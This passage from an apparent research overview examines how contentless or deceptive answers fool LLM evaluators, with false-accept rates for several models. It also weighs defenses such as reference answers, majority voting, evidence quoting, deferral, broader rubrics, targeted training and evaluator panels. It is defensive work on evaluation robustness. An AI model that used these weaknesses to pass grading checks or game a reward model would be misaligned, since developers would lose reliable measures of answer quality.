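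A minimum length would also stop those phrases, but it would reject "29.5 days", a complete answer to a question about the length of the Moon's cycle. Padding also defeats it easily. Developers should therefore test such a rule on past valid answers before using it, and base it on what the question requires. For example, if the answer has to contain a number, a program can check for one.

Reference answers are a weak defense on their own. Every false accept in the table of contentless responses happened with a correct reference in the prompt. Leaving out the question greatly reduced false accepts in mathematics, where the evaluator can often compare two final results. On a more varied set of reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 50.1% of the contentless responses without the question, compared with 62.3% with it. Zhao and colleagues warn that answers to general questions often can't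 be graded without the question. For example, an evaluator can't interpret "the second one" without knowing what was asked, so leaving out the question could also cause false rejects.

Having the evaluator reason first and taking a majority vote over five replies had inconsistent effects. On average, this method lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On grade-school math, the larger model still accepted 95.5% of the contentless responses. More reasoning gives a model more chances to detect that an answer has no content, but also more chances to solve the problem itself and credit the answer with that solution.

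Requiring evidence from the answer might prevent that. An evaluator could quote the words that earned each point, as AutoSCORE does in a structured form, and a program could check that those words appear in the answer. An invented explanation would fail the check. None of these studies tested this defense against deceptive answers, and it wouldn't help against a false claim that the evaluator quotes accurately and treats as true.

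Deferral also leaves more answers for people to grade. Deng and colleagues ran their evaluator ten times on each ordinary answer and left the answer to a person if too few of the runs agreed. With five labels, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% increased accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the share of answers graded automatically fell from 92.8% to 54%. With two labels, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.1% and the share fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. They didn't test deferral on their deceptive texts. In the other study, some false accepts remained after majority voting, which suggests that repeated runs can agree on a wrong verdict.

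### Broader rubrics and trained evaluators

A broader rubric can improve grading on ordinary pairs of answers too. On JudgeBench, Fu and colleagues' five-role method raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 67.8% with a single-role rubric to 74.8%. Writing more criteria without adding roles was less effective. Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.1% with the five roles, but only 45.1% when it wrote a single-role rubric five times and pooled the results. Having a model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 57.1%.

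These figures come from choosing between answers, so they don't measure how many valid answers a broader rubric would reject at a fixed pass mark. The risk of rejecting valid answers is greatest if an answer must pass each new criterion. Writing the rubric also takes five calls instead of one, and checking more criteria takes more calls or longer ones.

Special training had the clearest effect on responses with no content. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train an evaluator. They added 20,000 examples that contained only the opening sentence of a solution, all labeled as wrong, and trained a new evaluator on the combined set. The three models below share a 7-billion-parameter base model. The last two columns give their accuracy on two collections of answers with human-checked labels.

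| Evaluator | Contentless responses accepted | Highest single rate | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without special training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Trained with 20,000 added openings | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% | 84.40% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. The added examples removed nearly all of the remaining false accepts, while overall accuracy fell by about half a point on one collection and rose by about two points on the other. False rejects therefore probably increased little, if at all, although overall accuracy doesn't separate them from false accepts.

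The protection is also narrow. The training examples were openings of solutions, as were many of the test responses, though the researchers kept the exact test phrases out of training. They leave other patterns, such as phrases that imitate checking or correcting one's own work, to future research. Training a model to recognize empty answers would not necessarily help it detect a fluent answer with an invented return policy.

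### Why a panel may not help

A deceptive answer can push most of a panel's honest scores in the same wrong direction, and even a median then follows them.

Tests with contentless responses show that how well a panel of evaluators resists them depends heavily on its members. On high-school math, a single punctuation mark fooled Llama 3 70B on 91.7% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B on 86.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 53.6%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would accept it about 90% of the time, far more often than Claude alone. The same mark fooled Qwen2.5-7B on 29.6% of questions, GPT-4o on 10.0% and o1 on 6.4%. With independent errors, a majority of those three would accept it about 5% of the time. But if every question that fooled o1 also fooled GPT-4o, and every question that fooled GPT-4o also fooled Qwen, the majority would accept it 10% of the time, more often than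 o1 alone.

Agreement within a panel doesn't reveal the problem either. On one of the four preference datasets used by Roy and colleagues, two rubrics produced almost the same agreement among evaluators (alphas of 0.805 and 0.811), but their verified fool rates were 68.7% and 29.5%.

A developer can test whether a panel's members share a weakness by giving them all the same deceptive answers and counting how often a majority accepts each one. If most members fail on the same answers, adding another language model is unlikely to help much. A different kind of check, such as running submitted code, looking up a citation or recalculating a number, is more likely to help.
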